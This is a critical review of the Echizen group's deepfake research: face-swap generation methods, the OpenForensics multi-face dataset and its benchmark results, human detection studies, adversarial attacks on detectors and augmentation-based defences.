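# Making and detecting deepfakes in unrestricted real-world media: the work of Isao Echizen's group

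## The 2022 chapter and its review of how fake faces are made and detected

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, so that it passes for real. Most research on detecting deepfakes concerns faces, and since 2018 several detectors have scored above 95 per cent on standard test collections. In *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argue that such scores do not carry over to the pictures people share. Detectors reach these scores in the laboratory, on images with plain backgrounds and "a single clear front-view face". One of the two detectors they cite for very high laboratory accuracy is their own. Shared pictures can have several people, turned heads, hair and hands across faces, bad light and heavy compression. They write that strong detectors "generally do not work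 well" under these conditions, which researchers call "in the wild".

Trung-Nghia Le, Huy H. Nguyen, Junichi Yamagishi and Isao Echizen wrote the chapter at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. Echizen spent ten years at Hitachi, moved to NII in 2007 and has directed its research centre for synthetic media since 2021, according to his slides (Echizen, 2024). Yamagishi is the centre's deputy director, according to the *Research Results* page of JST, a public agency that helped to fund the work. The chapter appeared in *Frontiers in Fake Media Generation and Detection*, which Khosravy, Echizen and Babaguchi (2022) edited for Springer. Nguyen's publication page, *Journal Papers*, lists it on pages 81 to 107. The group published another chapter that year, *Capsule-Forensics Networks for Deepfake Detection*, in the similarly named *Handbook of Digital Face Manipulation and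 Detection*.

Most of the chapter reviews other people's work. It also contains two small experiments, one on fooling detectors and one on strengthening them, and a forecast that fakes will spread beyond faces.

### From two autoencoders to a single photograph

The original face swap appeared in autumn 2017 as a script for putting other people's faces into pornographic videos, without an accompanying academic paper. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) explains how it works. The script uses an autoencoder, a network with two halves. An encoder compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The early version took faces of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours and compressed each one from 12,288 numbers to 1,024. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the difference between the rebuilt face and the original.

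To replace person A's face with person B's, the forger collects many aligned pictures of each and trains two autoencoders, one to rebuild each person's face. The autoencoders share an encoder but have separate decoders. Because the encoder is trained on both people, it tends to record what varies from picture to picture (light, position, expression), while each decoder stores the fixed features of its own person. The forger then encodes each frame of A and runs the code through B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression and lighting. These faces are blended back into the video. Le and colleagues describe the exchange of decoders but leave out the shared encoder. The method depends on it because nothing would make two separately trained encoders give the same expression the same code.

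B's decoder learns only from the training pictures. If none of them shows B in profile, it has little basis for drawing a profile, so the forger needs footage of both people from many angles and in many expressions. The trained networks then work only for that pair. Afchar and colleagues put the training time at several days on ordinary processors, and *FaceForensics++* (2019), the paper behind a widely used test collection, mentions the same drawback. The short code also loses fine detail, which leaves the new face slightly blurred. A longer code does not help much, because it lets A's own features through and the result starts to look like A again.

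Generative adversarial networks (GANs) came next. A GAN consists of two networks that improve by competing: one makes images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Le and colleagues credit GANs with removing the need for pictures of the particular people involved. This is only partly right, since they also list FaceSwap-GAN, from 2018, among the tools that need a lot of data on both people. Training on many different people removed that need, because it taught a network to separate a person's identity from their pose. *CA-IDD* (2026), a more recent paper on face swapping, describes the SimSwap method as one that separates identity from a face's other attributes and can insert a new person's identity without retraining. The developer of such a "one-shot" method gathers a large collection of faces once and then needs only a single picture of the victim, so anyone with a photograph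 online became a possible target.

### Four kinds of manipulation and their faults

The chapter sorts deepfakes by what the forger changes.

- Identity swapping replaces one person's face with another's and keeps the original expression. The 2017 script did this with celebrities and pornographic actors.
- Expression reenactment keeps the identity and transfers another person's expressions, sometimes with the head movements. With Face2Face, from 2016, someone sitting at an ordinary webcam can drive the face of a speaker in an existing video. (Face2Face uses conventional graphics and no deep learning, but the chapter counts it among the deepfakes.)
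- Face synthesis produces a face that belongs to nobody. StyleGAN, from 2019, does so at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.
- Attribute manipulation edits features such as hair, age, skin colour or glasses. The phone app FaceApp can change a user's age or hairstyle.

These kinds of forgery can be combined. FSGAN, from 2019, both swaps faces and reenacts expressions, and the group's OpenForensics dataset was made by swapping edited, GAN-made faces into real photographs.

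Le and colleagues attributed several flaws in the generators of 2021 to poor performance on faces unlike those in the training data. Resolution and quality were often low, and the newer methods that improved them needed more than 1.5 million training images. Blending left odd colours and patterns along the edge of the inserted face. Developers had trained mostly on frontal views, so turned heads came out distorted. Hair or glasses in front of the face also caused visible errors.

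Researchers built detectors based on these faults. Some checked for unnatural blinking, inconsistent head poses, or the wrong colour in irises and teeth. A method called Face X-ray searched for the seam around an inserted face. This made it less dependent on any one generator, since every method that pastes a face into a picture creates a seam, though a wholly synthetic picture has none. A network may also learn to rely on a fault that its designers did not specify. When Afchar and colleagues examined which parts of an image drove their detector, they found strong responses around the eyes in real faces and in the background in fakes. They concluded that the network had picked up the autoencoder's blur. A detector that depends on a fault stops working when generators no longer produce it.

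Newer face-swapping methods have overcome some of these faults. MegaFS (2021) already produced swaps at megapixel resolution, according to *CA-IDD*. Developers have since turned to diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise in steps, and *ALADDIN* (2026) distils such a model so that it swaps an identity in one step. The survey *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) cites methods designed for turned and partly hidden faces.

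### Cropping a face or processing the whole picture

Le and colleagues distinguish two designs for deepfake detectors. In the conventional one, a separate program finds a face and cuts it out, and a classifier then labels the crop real or fake. They acknowledge in a footnote that "deepfake detection" usually means only this, and that "classification" would be the accurate word. In the other design, which they call end-to-end, a single network takes in the whole image, draws a box around every face and labels each one. Some versions also do segmentation, marking the exact pixels of each real or forged face. Le and colleagues name only two works of this second type, both from 2021, one of them their own.

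If a forger replaces one face in a photograph of eight wedding guests, the conventional design can fail before the classifier runs. The face finder may miss the forged guest if they stand half behind someone's shoulder. The classifier then receives only the seven genuine faces, labels them all correctly, and the picture passes as genuine. If the finder does catch the forged face, it may be only thirty pixels across, and enlarging it to the classifier's input size adds no information. Cropping also removes the neighbouring guests, whose light and grain might have revealed the forgery. Finally, a single verdict on the picture requires combining eight scores. If the seven real faces each score 0.05 for "fake" and the forged one scores 0.95, the average is 0.16, which suggests that the photograph is genuine.

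Some of these problems are not inherent in cropping. A system that crops faces can report the highest score instead of the average, or list the faces separately. An end-to-end network can also miss a partly hidden face. Its advantage is that training penalises it for missing a forged face, whereas general face detectors were not developed with forgeries in mind.

The group's three earlier detectors all start by cropping out the face. MesoNet, from 2018, is a pair of very small networks with about 28,000 adjustable values each. Afchar and colleagues tested it on faces from 175 forged videos downloaded from the internet, together with real faces from similar sources. The better network correctly labelled 91.7 per cent of single frames, and 98.4 per cent of videos when they averaged its scores over each video's frames. They describe the test conditions as those of real diffusion on the internet,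 which is fair for the compression and the origin of the fakes. But before testing, they removed misaligned faces and regions wrongly detected as faces by hand. Nobody does that in practice, so the scores leave out errors made in cropping, the stage at which the wedding photograph goes wrong.

Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen (2018), in *Capsule-Forensics*, kept the design and changed the classifier. Their program finds each face, scales it to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to three "capsules", small sub-networks whose agreement decides between real and fake. On the MesoNet collection it correctly classified 95.9 per cent of frames and 99.2 per cent of videos. On frames from Face2Face videos, strong compression reduced its accuracy from 99.4 to 81.0 per cent, the sixth-largest drop among the eleven detectors compared.

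The multi-task network comes closest to the newer design, because it also marks which pixels the forger altered. Nguyen, Fang and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Multi-task Learning For Detecting and Segmenting Manipulated Facial Images and Videos*. It is an autoencoder whose decoder has two branches, one that draws a mask of the altered pixels and one that rebuilds the input. The encoded features are used to classify the face as real or fake. The network works on a cropped face of 256 by 256 pixels and cannot search a crowd. Trained only on Face2Face fakes, it was right 92.8 per cent of the time on other Face2Face videos. On fakes from two generators absent from its training, it was right 52.3 per cent of the time (the Deepfakes autoencoder) and 54.1 per cent (FaceSwap, a graphics program), where guessing would give 50. The masks' pixel accuracy fell less, from 90 per cent to 70 on Deepfakes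 and 85 on FaceSwap. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the network further on ten frames from each of 100 real and 100 FaceSwap videos, its accuracy on FaceSwap rose to 83.7 per cent. A defender who can get even a few examples from a new generator can therefore improve detection considerably.

The same design won Facebook's 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, which drew 2,265 submissions. The winning team ran a face finder followed by a classifier, and its log loss was 0.43. Log loss is a measure of error on which a perfect detector scores 0 and one that always gives a 50% probability scores 0.69.

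### What the datasets held

Cropping dominated partly because end-to-end training needs pictures with several faces, each labeled, and these were scarce. Le and colleagues compare ten datasets published up to 2021, counting distinct fakes and leaving out copies that differ only by blur, compression or similar changes.

| Dataset | Year | Distinct fakes | Several faces per image | Hidden faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
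| DF-TIMIT | 2018 | 320 | no | no |
| UADFV | 2019 | 49 | no | no |
| FaceForensics++ | 2019 | 4,000 | no | no |
| Google DFD | 2019 | 3,068 | no | no |
| Facebook DFDC | 2020 | 104,500 | no | no |
| Celeb-DF | 2020 | 5,639 | no | no |
| DeeperForensics | 2020 | 1,000 | no | no |
| WildDeepfake | 2020 | 707 | no | no |
| FFIW | 2021 | 10,000 | yes | no |
| OpenForensics | 2021 | 70,325 | yes | yes |

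Larger datasets were not necessarily more varied in this way. Facebook's, the largest, has the same two "no" entries as UADFV, which has only 49 fakes. Using fakes from a realistic source did not bring this variety either, since WildDeepfake collects fakes that had circulated online but stores them as sequences of single faces. The researchers who made the comparison also made the dataset in its last row, and the columns suit that dataset. Someone interested in sound, or in how people move over time, would have chosen other columns and found other gaps.

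Even so, the comparison supports the factual half of the chapter's claim. Until 2021 researchers mostly tested detectors on one clear face at a time, and high scores on such material are no evidence of how well a detector works on a crowded photograph. The other half of the claim can't be established by a literature review, because it concerns how many points a detector loses when a picture holds eight faces instead of one, or when a hand covers a mouth. Measuring that requires changing one condition while keeping the others fixed. This matters because, in the older results, the multi-task network fell to near chance even on neat crops of single faces, where the main novelty was the generator. A detector that fails on shared pictures may be failing simply because the generator is new to it, while the crowd, the pose and the bad light contribute little.

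## The OpenForensics dataset and what people and models made of it

OpenForensics allows part of that comparison because one process made all of its fakes, while the crowds, lighting and picture quality vary. In *OpenForensics*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) presented the dataset as the first large collection for finding forged faces among real ones. It contains 115,325 images with about 334,000 faces, an average of 2.9 per image.

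### Building the fakes

The group began with Google Open Images, a public collection of photographs. They removed pictures without people and pictures whose faces were not real, such as those in cartoons or on banknotes, magazine pages, dolls and statues. This left 45,473 photographs.

A program then extracted every face and checked whether it was large and sharp enough to forge. Chance decided which of the suitable faces to replace, so genuine and forged faces can appear side by side in one picture. The forging ran in a loop:

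1. The program computed the face's latent code, the list of numbers from which a GAN draws a face, and changed it by random amounts.
2. The GAN drew the face for the new code, which belongs to nobody.
3. The program turned this face to match the pose of the original.
4. It cut out either the whole face or the area inside the facial landmarks (points marking the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw) and blended it into the original. Poisson blending, the technique used here, keeps the contrasts inside a pasted patch but shifts its colours so that they match at the border.
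5. A simple XceptionNet classifier, which the group had trained to tell real faces from forged ones, judged the result. If it took the face for real, the forgery went into the photograph. Otherwise the program discarded the face and generated another.

Unlike the 2017 script, the loop needs no new training for each pair of people. It produces faces of 512 by 512 pixels, while older methods typically stayed below 256 by 256. But the identities are random, and someone forging a photograph to harm or deceive usually wants to show a particular person. The last step discards every fake that a simple classifier can catch, so the remaining fakes are harder to detect than the generator's unfiltered output. A careful forger might filter the same way, so the collection may resemble careful forgeries more than careless ones.

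Because the program placed each forgery, the group knows exactly which pixels are false. Every face comes with a real or forged label, a bounding box, a pixel mask, the outline of the forged area and a set of facial landmarks. Fakes found on the internet would be hard to label this precisely, since the original picture is usually missing.

### The challenge set and its "unknown generators"

Le and colleagues randomly divided the finished images into training, validation and test-development sets in a ratio of about 60:10:30. They then made a fourth subset, test-challenge, to imitate the conditions of real scenes.

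| Subset | Images | Faces | Faces per image | Share of faces forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 44,122 | 151,364 | 3.43 | 44% |
| Validation | 7,308 | 15,352 | 2.10 | 69% |
| Test-development | 18,895 | 49,750 | 2.63 | 58% |
| Test-challenge | 45,000 | 117,670 | 2.61 | 58% |

The challenge images went through perturbations from six groups, singly or mixed, at three strengths:

- colour changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, histogram adjustment or conversion to grey;
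- edge changes: detecting the edges in a picture and altering them;
- block-wise distortion: pixelation, or merging similar colours into fewer ones;
- corruption: JPEG compression, noise, missing pixels, elastic stretching or a jigsaw-like shuffling of pieces;
- filters: blur, motion blur, sharpening or embossing;
- weather: artificial fog, cloud, sun, frost, snow or rain.

Many of the pictures people share have been JPEG-compressed, blurred or changed in brightness, but hardly any have been jigsaw-shuffled or embossed. The group reported one set of scores for all 45,000 images, so a reader cannot tell how much of a model's drop in performance came from compression and how much from jigsaw shuffling.

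In the 2022 chapter, Le and colleagues describe this subset differently, as "created by unknown generators", and label the results on the two test sets as results for seen and unseen methods of generation. If "generator" means a method of forging faces, this description conflicts with the counts in the dataset paper. The training, validation and test-development sets hold 44,122 + 7,308 + 18,895 = 70,325 images, the full number of distinct fakes, so the challenge set's 45,000 images must be altered copies of pictures already in the collection. In the table, the challenge set matches the test-development set in faces per image and in the share of forged faces, and differs clearly from the other two sets, which suggests that the copies were made from the test-development pictures. If so, the group made between two and three altered copies of each.

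Researchers who have used the dataset read it in the same way. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *COMICS*, describe the challenge images as processed with operations such as colour manipulation and random noise. The chapter's wording may be loose rather than mistaken, since it also uses "generators" for the alterations themselves, which are applied to the training images when classifiers are trained for "seen" generators. Still, a reader who takes the word in its usual sense will wrongly conclude that the benchmark tests detectors on new ways of forging faces. The challenge set introduces new perturbations but uses the same generator as the other test set.

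The dataset's 70,325 images come from 45,473 photographs, so many photographs must appear more than once with different forged faces. If the group divided the images at random without keeping the versions of each photograph together, some versions would be in the training set and others in the test set. A model could then be tested on backgrounds that were in its training data, which is the weakness Le and colleagues criticise in earlier collections made from video.

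### Two hundred people look for fakes

The group also tested how well people recognise the forgeries. They recruited 200 participants, 80 of whom research deepfakes, and compared OpenForensics with four older datasets.

Participants first rated the realism of forged heads, cropped from their pictures, on a scale from 1 (clearly fake) to 5 (clearly real). OpenForensics averaged 4.0, Celeb-DF 3.2, DFDC and DeeperForensics 2.8, and FaceForensics++ 1.3. Participants then judged whether heads were real or forged, with equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Their accuracy was 59.7 per cent on OpenForensics, 68.7 on Celeb-DF, 72.0 on DFDC, 82.0 on FaceForensics++ and 82.9 on DeeperForensics. The experts identified more fakes than the other participants, but they also mistook low-quality real faces in FaceForensics++ for forgeries. Le and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence,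 since the experts expected GANs to produce such faces.

In the last task, participants saw 160 pictures, each showing several people, and said how many of the faces were forged. They were right for 86 per cent of the pictures with no forged faces. Accuracy tended to drop as the number of forged faces rose, reaching 0 per cent for pictures with more than seven.

The zero is less surprising than it looks, because an answer counts only if the total is right, and each extra face adds another chance of error. Someone who judges each face correctly 59.7 per cent of the time, the rate for cropped heads, would judge all eight faces correctly in only 1.6 per cent of eight-face pictures (0.597⁸ ≈ 0.016), even if crowding did not make individual faces harder to judge. The dataset averages about 1.5 forged faces per image, so probably few pictures had more than seven.

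The 86 per cent is harder to reconcile with the results for cropped heads. At the same error rate, a person would judge all three faces in a genuine picture to be real only 21 per cent of the time. Participants evidently assumed that the faces in a group photograph were real, so the task measured their tendency to trust as well as their ability to detect forgeries. Le and colleagues also explain the pattern this way, suggesting that people check each face less carefully when there are many.

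The other people in a scene can also help viewers spot a fake. In *Seeing Through Deepfakes*, Hu, Fan and Sim (2025) had four students examine 2,000 multi-face fakes from OpenForensics and two video collections and note what revealed each one. Jerky or inconsistent motion accounted for 34.2 per cent of the cases, differences between the faces in sharpness, colour or light for 31.5 per cent, a gaze that did not fit the group for 25.0 per cent, and a face of the wrong age or sex for its body for 7.5 per cent. When the researchers blocked the motion, the neighbouring faces, the eyes or the bodies in further samples, online workers detected fakes less well. Cropping an image to the head keeps the eyes but removes the neighbouring faces and the body. OpenForensics contains only still images, so it lacks motion, the most common cue.

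### How the models scored

The group trained ten existing object detectors, programs developed to find things such as cars and dogs in photographs, to find real and forged faces instead. All ten had the same underlying image network and trained on the same unaltered images. (Two further models drew masks without boxes.)

The group scored the models by average precision (AP). A model returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A box is correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Accepting less confident boxes finds more faces but also lets in more errors. AP averages the share of correct boxes over the whole range, from accepting only the most confident boxes to accepting them all. The version used here, named after the COCO collection of labelled photographs, also averages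 over ten overlap thresholds, from 50 to 95 per cent, and over the two labels. An AP of 54 therefore does not mean that a model judged 54 per cent of the faces correctly.

| Model | AP, test-development | AP, test-challenge | AP on small faces, test-development | AP on small faces, test-challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendMask | 87.0 | 53.9 | 32.7 | 13.5 |
| CenterMask | 85.5 | 0.03 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
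| PolarMask | 85.0 | 51.7 | 27.4 | 12.3 |
| CondInst | 84.0 | 52.7 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| MEInst | 82.8 | 46.1 | 26.0 | 8.6 |
| RetinaMask | 80.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 12.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 79.2 | 42.1 | 29.9 | 11.8 |
| MS R-CNN | 79.0 | 42.2 | 29.5 | 11.8 |
| YOLACT++ | 72.9 | 53.7 | 20.9 | 11.1 |
| YOLACT | 68.1 | 49.4 | 12.5 | 5.6 |

Every model lost at least 18 points when the pictures were altered. Scores on clean pictures did not predict the loss well. YOLACT++ was second from last on the test-development set but came within 0.2 points of BlendMask on the challenge set. CenterMask fell from 85.5 to 0.03, which Le and colleagues attribute to noise in its output, where almost every box was wrong. Nine other models with similar training still scored between 42 and 54, so the problem seems specific to CenterMask or its set-up and is weak evidence about detectors in general.

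On a second measure, taken at BlendMask's best confidence setting, the share of its boxes that were wrong rose from 2.4 to 26.5 per cent, and the share of faces it missed rose from 6.2 to 37.4 per cent. The error in the position of the correct boxes grew much less, from 6.2 to 10.6, so BlendMask still located the faces it got right fairly accurately. These figures do not separate overlooked faces from misjudged ones, because a forged face labelled real counts both as a missed forgery and as a wrong "real" box.

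Small faces were hard for the models even in clean pictures. By the COCO convention, a small object covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a guest's face at the back of a wedding photograph. BlendMask scored 32.7 on small faces, 86.3 on medium ones and 88.0 on large ones. The gap between small and large faces is wider than the gap between clean and altered pictures, but forgery is only part of the reason. A three-pixel error matters much more for a small box than for a large one, so small objects usually score lower on this measure. The program also checked the size of each face before forging it, which probably left few small forgeries to learn from. The benchmark doesn't include the same models trained only to find faces, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the difficulty of telling real faces from fake ones.

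### Detectors since 2021

Better training recovered much of the loss on altered pictures. Zhang and colleagues built their system, COMICS, on BlendMask, adding a module that emphasises fine detail and using contrastive learning. COMICS makes two differently altered versions of each training picture, then learns to give faces with the same label similar internal descriptions and faces with different labels dissimilar ones. It does the same with pixels to separate the forged area of a face from the genuine area around it. On the test-development set, COMICS scored an AP of 88.2, barely above BlendMask's 87.0, but on the challenge set it raised AP from 53.9 to 74.6. Its score for small faces in the challenge set was still only 19.2.

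COMICS had an advantage because its training alterations included colour changes, conversion to grey and noise, which all occur in the challenge set but were absent from the 2021 models' training. The gain shows that such models can score higher than they did in 2021, and suggests that the earlier low scores came partly from training only on clean pictures.

Hu and colleagues built their detector, HICOM, around the cues that people had reported, with separate modules for motion, differences between faces, gaze, and the match between face and body. They report that HICOM judged every face correctly in 97.8 per cent of clean OpenForensics pictures and in 78.6 per cent under the six kinds of perturbation, none of which it had seen in training. It judged 99.3 per cent of individual faces correctly in clean pictures and 91.2 per cent in perturbed ones. With an average of 2.6 faces per picture,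 a detector that is right about 91.2 per cent of faces would be expected to get about 79 per cent of pictures entirely right (0.912^2.6 ≈ 0.787), so the errors accumulate roughly as they would if each face were in a separate photograph.

Their comparison also gives little support to the idea that a detector must be designed for crowds. TALL, a detector made for single faces, got 77.1 per cent of the perturbed pictures entirely right, 1.5 points behind HICOM but ahead of every other multi-face method they tested, including COMICS at 73.0.

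The most recent result on the dataset addresses crowding more directly. In *IMFD*, Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026) adapted a vision-language model, which takes a picture with a written instruction and answers in text. One part of the system finds the faces and adds their coordinates to the instruction, and the model replies with the identifying numbers of the fake ones. A picture counts as correct only if a system names every fake face and no real ones. On the test-development set, IMFD was correct on 77 per cent of pictures, against 40 per cent for COMICS. On 1,522 pictures with three or more faces, the figures were 40 and 33 per cent. Choi and colleagues did not test either system on the challenge set.

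They also ran IMFD with the true position of every face supplied. Its accuracy was then 94 per cent on all pictures and 87 per cent on those with more faces, a drop of 7 points. The end-to-end version, which had to find the faces itself, dropped 37 points. This is consistent with the chapter's view that finding the faces is a weak point in crowded pictures. It also shows that putting both steps into one system does not remove the weakness.

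Comparisons between these papers are unreliable. Hu and colleagues found that COMICS judged every face correctly in 93.7 per cent of clean OpenForensics pictures, while Choi and colleagues report 40 per cent on a very similar measure. The two teams probably used different methods to convert the model's boxes into real-or-fake judgments.

Most pictures in the dataset may show only a few faces. If the 1,522 pictures are all the test-development pictures with three or more faces, the other 92 per cent show only one or two, and a small number of large groups produces the average of 2.6 faces per picture.

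### One source of fakes

A single pipeline made every forgery, so a change of generator cannot explain differences between clean and altered pictures, or between small groups and large ones. With fakes gathered from the internet, the generator cannot be ruled out this way, because the method, the subject and the compression all vary together. However, the dataset contains no fakes that anyone made to deceive, and none that had circulated. Its forgeries also date from 2021, and a detector can do well on it without having been tested on faces from a diffusion model. The group intended to keep enlarging the collection, but their project page, *OpenForensics Dataset*, lists only version 1.0.0.

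OpenForensics also has relatively few images without a forged face, as Choi and colleagues note. Most pictures on a social network are genuine, so a detector that wrongly flagged one in twenty of them would be a nuisance. OpenForensics is a weak test for this error, because most of its real faces appear in the same picture as a fake one.

Results from the HICOM detector give some idea of how much OpenForensics leaves out by using a single forgery pipeline. Unseen perturbations lowered HICOM's accuracy on single faces in OpenForensics by 8 points. Hu and colleagues also trained it on one of two video collections, DF-Platter or FFIW, and tested it on ManualFake, a collection of fakes made with commercial software and passed through social networks. Accuracy fell from 97.2 to 70.7 per cent after training on DF-Platter, and from 94.7 to 72.8 per cent after training on FFIW. ManualFake differs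 from the training videos in software, subjects and compression, so the drop of 22 to 27 points cannot be attributed to any one of them. It is still about three times the drop that perturbations caused on OpenForensics, where the test forgeries came from the same pipeline as the training forgeries.

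## The chapter's experiments on fooling and strengthening detectors

The OpenForensics benchmark covers networks that search a whole picture. In the 2022 chapter, Le and colleagues added two experiments on classifiers, which judge one cropped face at a time. In the first, they made small, calculated changes to images to mislead the classifiers. In the second, they tried to train classifiers to cope with the blur, noise, fog and other perturbations of the test-challenge set.

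On unaltered faces, XceptionNet labelled 99.22 per cent of the test-development set correctly and EfficientNet-B4 99.58 per cent, far more than people had managed. The group had kept only forgeries that fooled an earlier XceptionNet, but a new XceptionNet trained on the finished forgeries found traces that the first had missed. Using a single pipeline to make all the forgeries probably made them easier to detect.

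### Why a small change can reverse a verdict

A colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels consists of 270,000 numbers. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture fake if the total is above a threshold. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how small changes to the picture can mislead such a classifier. Suppose an attacker raises each of the n numbers by a tiny amount ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. Every change then raises the total, and if the weights have an average size of m, the total rises by ε × m × n. A change of ε may be too small to see, but its combined effect on the total grows with the number of pixels.

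Random noise of the same strength has much less effect, because most of its shifts cancel out. Its typical effect grows only with the square root of n, so with 270,000 numbers the calculated change moves the total several hundred times as far as the noise does. This is why a classifier that classifies noisy pictures correctly may still fail under an adversarial attack.

A deep network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker who has a copy of it can compute its gradient, which shows how much a tiny change in each input number changes the score. The attacker then uses the gradient in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this works because deep networks behave almost linearly, but that part of their explanation is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the path from a picture to its attacked version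 crossed many regions where the network followed different linear rules.

More recent theory suggests that the weakness does not depend on bad training data. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained convolutional networks with random weights. XceptionNet and EfficientNet are also convolutional networks. They proved that a single step along the gradient reverses the network's classification with at least 95 per cent probability. For most images, the size of the change needed, relative to the image, shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. The proof requires smooth networks whose layers do not widen much, and it does not cover trained detectors.

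### The attacks on two classifiers

Le and colleagues tried three standard attacks. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) changes the picture in one step. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time, and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. The table gives the percentage of faces that each classifier labelled correctly.

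| Classifier | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 99.22 | 76.98 | 10.92 | 8.19 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 99.58 | 19.76 | 8.39 | 12.96 |

XceptionNet was more robust than EfficientNet-B4 under FGSM, by 57 points, and under BIM, by 2.5 points, but EfficientNet-B4 did better by almost 5 points under PGD (misprinted as "PSD" in the chapter's table). The chapter's text is therefore wrong to describe EfficientNet-B4 as less robust under every attack. BIM and PGD are nearly the same method, so this reversal suggests that neither network is reliably stronger against repeated steps. XceptionNet's 77 per cent under FGSM is not a sign of real resistance either. FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the starting point, which may soon stop being accurate, and the attacks that recomputed the gradient brought XceptionNet down to about 10 per cent.

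An accuracy of 8.19 per cent is much worse than guessing. About 58 per cent of the test-development faces are forged, so a program that always answered "fake" would be right 58 per cent of the time. The classifier is systematically wrong because the attacker calculated each change to push the score away from the true answer. A defender could not solve this by reversing every answer. That would raise accuracy on the attacked pictures to 91.81 per cent, but it would lower XceptionNet's accuracy on untouched pictures to 0.78 per cent, and the defender does not know which pictures have been attacked.

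The figures also imply that the attacks worked on genuine faces. If they had worked only on forgeries, accuracy would have stayed near 42 per cent, the share of real faces. An attacker could therefore discredit a genuine photograph as well as pass off a fake one. Le and colleagues do not give separate results for real and fake faces. They also do not report how much they allowed the attacks to change an image, which makes their percentages hard to compare with those from other studies, although they do note that FGSM produced the least realistic pictures.

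Gradient attacks need access to a detector's internals, which a forger posting to a social network usually lacks. But the forger can calculate the changes on another network, and they often work on the detector too. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five detectors, including Xception, that they had trained on FaceForensics++. Their PGD attacks succeeded on 99.6 per cent of images when they calculated the changes on the same type of network as the target, and on 89.8 per cent when they used a different type.

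Newer detectors can still be fooled. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025), the accuracy of the strongest existing detector tested, D3, fell from 83.90 per cent to 1.75 per cent under PGD, and several others fell to zero. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) reports testing seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 against a different attack. D3 held up best in that test, and some of the others did no better than guessing. A detector's resistance to one attack evidently does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

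### Training on altered pictures

In the defence experiment, Le and colleagues trained three classifiers on clean OpenForensics faces and tested them on the challenge set, which used the same generator but added new perturbations. One of the classifiers, CapsuleNet, is a version of the group's capsule network. The researchers then trained each classifier further in one of two ways. They either applied the challenge set's kinds of perturbation to the training pictures, or treated the perturbations as unknown and used a network called CycleGAN to imitate them.

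| Defence | XceptionNet | EfficientNet-B4 | CapsuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.60 | 83.89 | 73.07 |
| Same perturbations | 98.68 | 93.67 | 95.99 |
| CycleGAN imitation | 78.93 | 85.99 | 76.30 |

Without a defence, XceptionNet scored almost 24 points lower than on clean faces, and EfficientNet-B4 almost 16 points lower. EfficientNet-B4 was the best of the three on perturbed pictures but much weaker than XceptionNet under FGSM, another sign that the two kinds of robustness are separate.

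Training on the same perturbations recovered most of the loss. This helps a defender who knows how pictures will be altered, such as a platform that compresses every upload in the same way. But it is an easy test of robustness, because the training and test pictures had the same alterations.

CycleGAN is meant for the harder case, in which the defender has a set of altered pictures but does not know how they were altered. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) designed it to learn the difference between two collections of images without matched pairs. For example, they could turn horses into zebras without any photograph of the same animal as both.

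CycleGAN trains two translators. Here G turns a clean picture x into an altered one, and F turns an altered picture y into a clean one. Each translator works against a second network that tries to tell its output from real members of the target collection. This is not enough, because G could turn every clean portrait into a convincing foggy portrait of somebody else. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for failing to return to the starting point:

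cycle loss = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

They compare this to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should give the original sentence. The penalty makes G more likely to keep the content of a picture while changing its style. Le and colleagues could then restyle their training faces, keep the original "real" or "fake" labels and train the classifiers on the results.

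CycleGAN raised accuracy by 3.3 points for XceptionNet, 2.1 for EfficientNet-B4 and 3.2 for CapsuleNet. For XceptionNet and CapsuleNet, this is about a seventh of the gain from training on the actual perturbations, and for EfficientNet-B4 about a fifth.

The design of CycleGAN may explain part of the shortfall. G produces one output for each input, whereas the challenge set has more than twenty kinds of alteration at three strengths. Many of these alterations destroy information. For example, F cannot recover the original colours from a grey picture, so G incurs a higher cycle penalty if it imitates the conversion to grey faithfully. Redrawing a face may also erase the faint traces of forgery that the classifier needs to learn. Le and colleagues did not test these explanations.

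### How new were the "unseen" conditions?

Le and colleagues conclude that data augmentation (adding altered copies of training pictures) makes classifiers more robust in "both seen and unseen situations". Their evidence for the unseen case is weak because they trained CycleGAN on the clean training pictures and the same challenge pictures they later used to test the classifiers. CycleGAN used no real-or-fake labels, but it was exposed to the test conditions. Even with this exposure, the gain was only two to three points.

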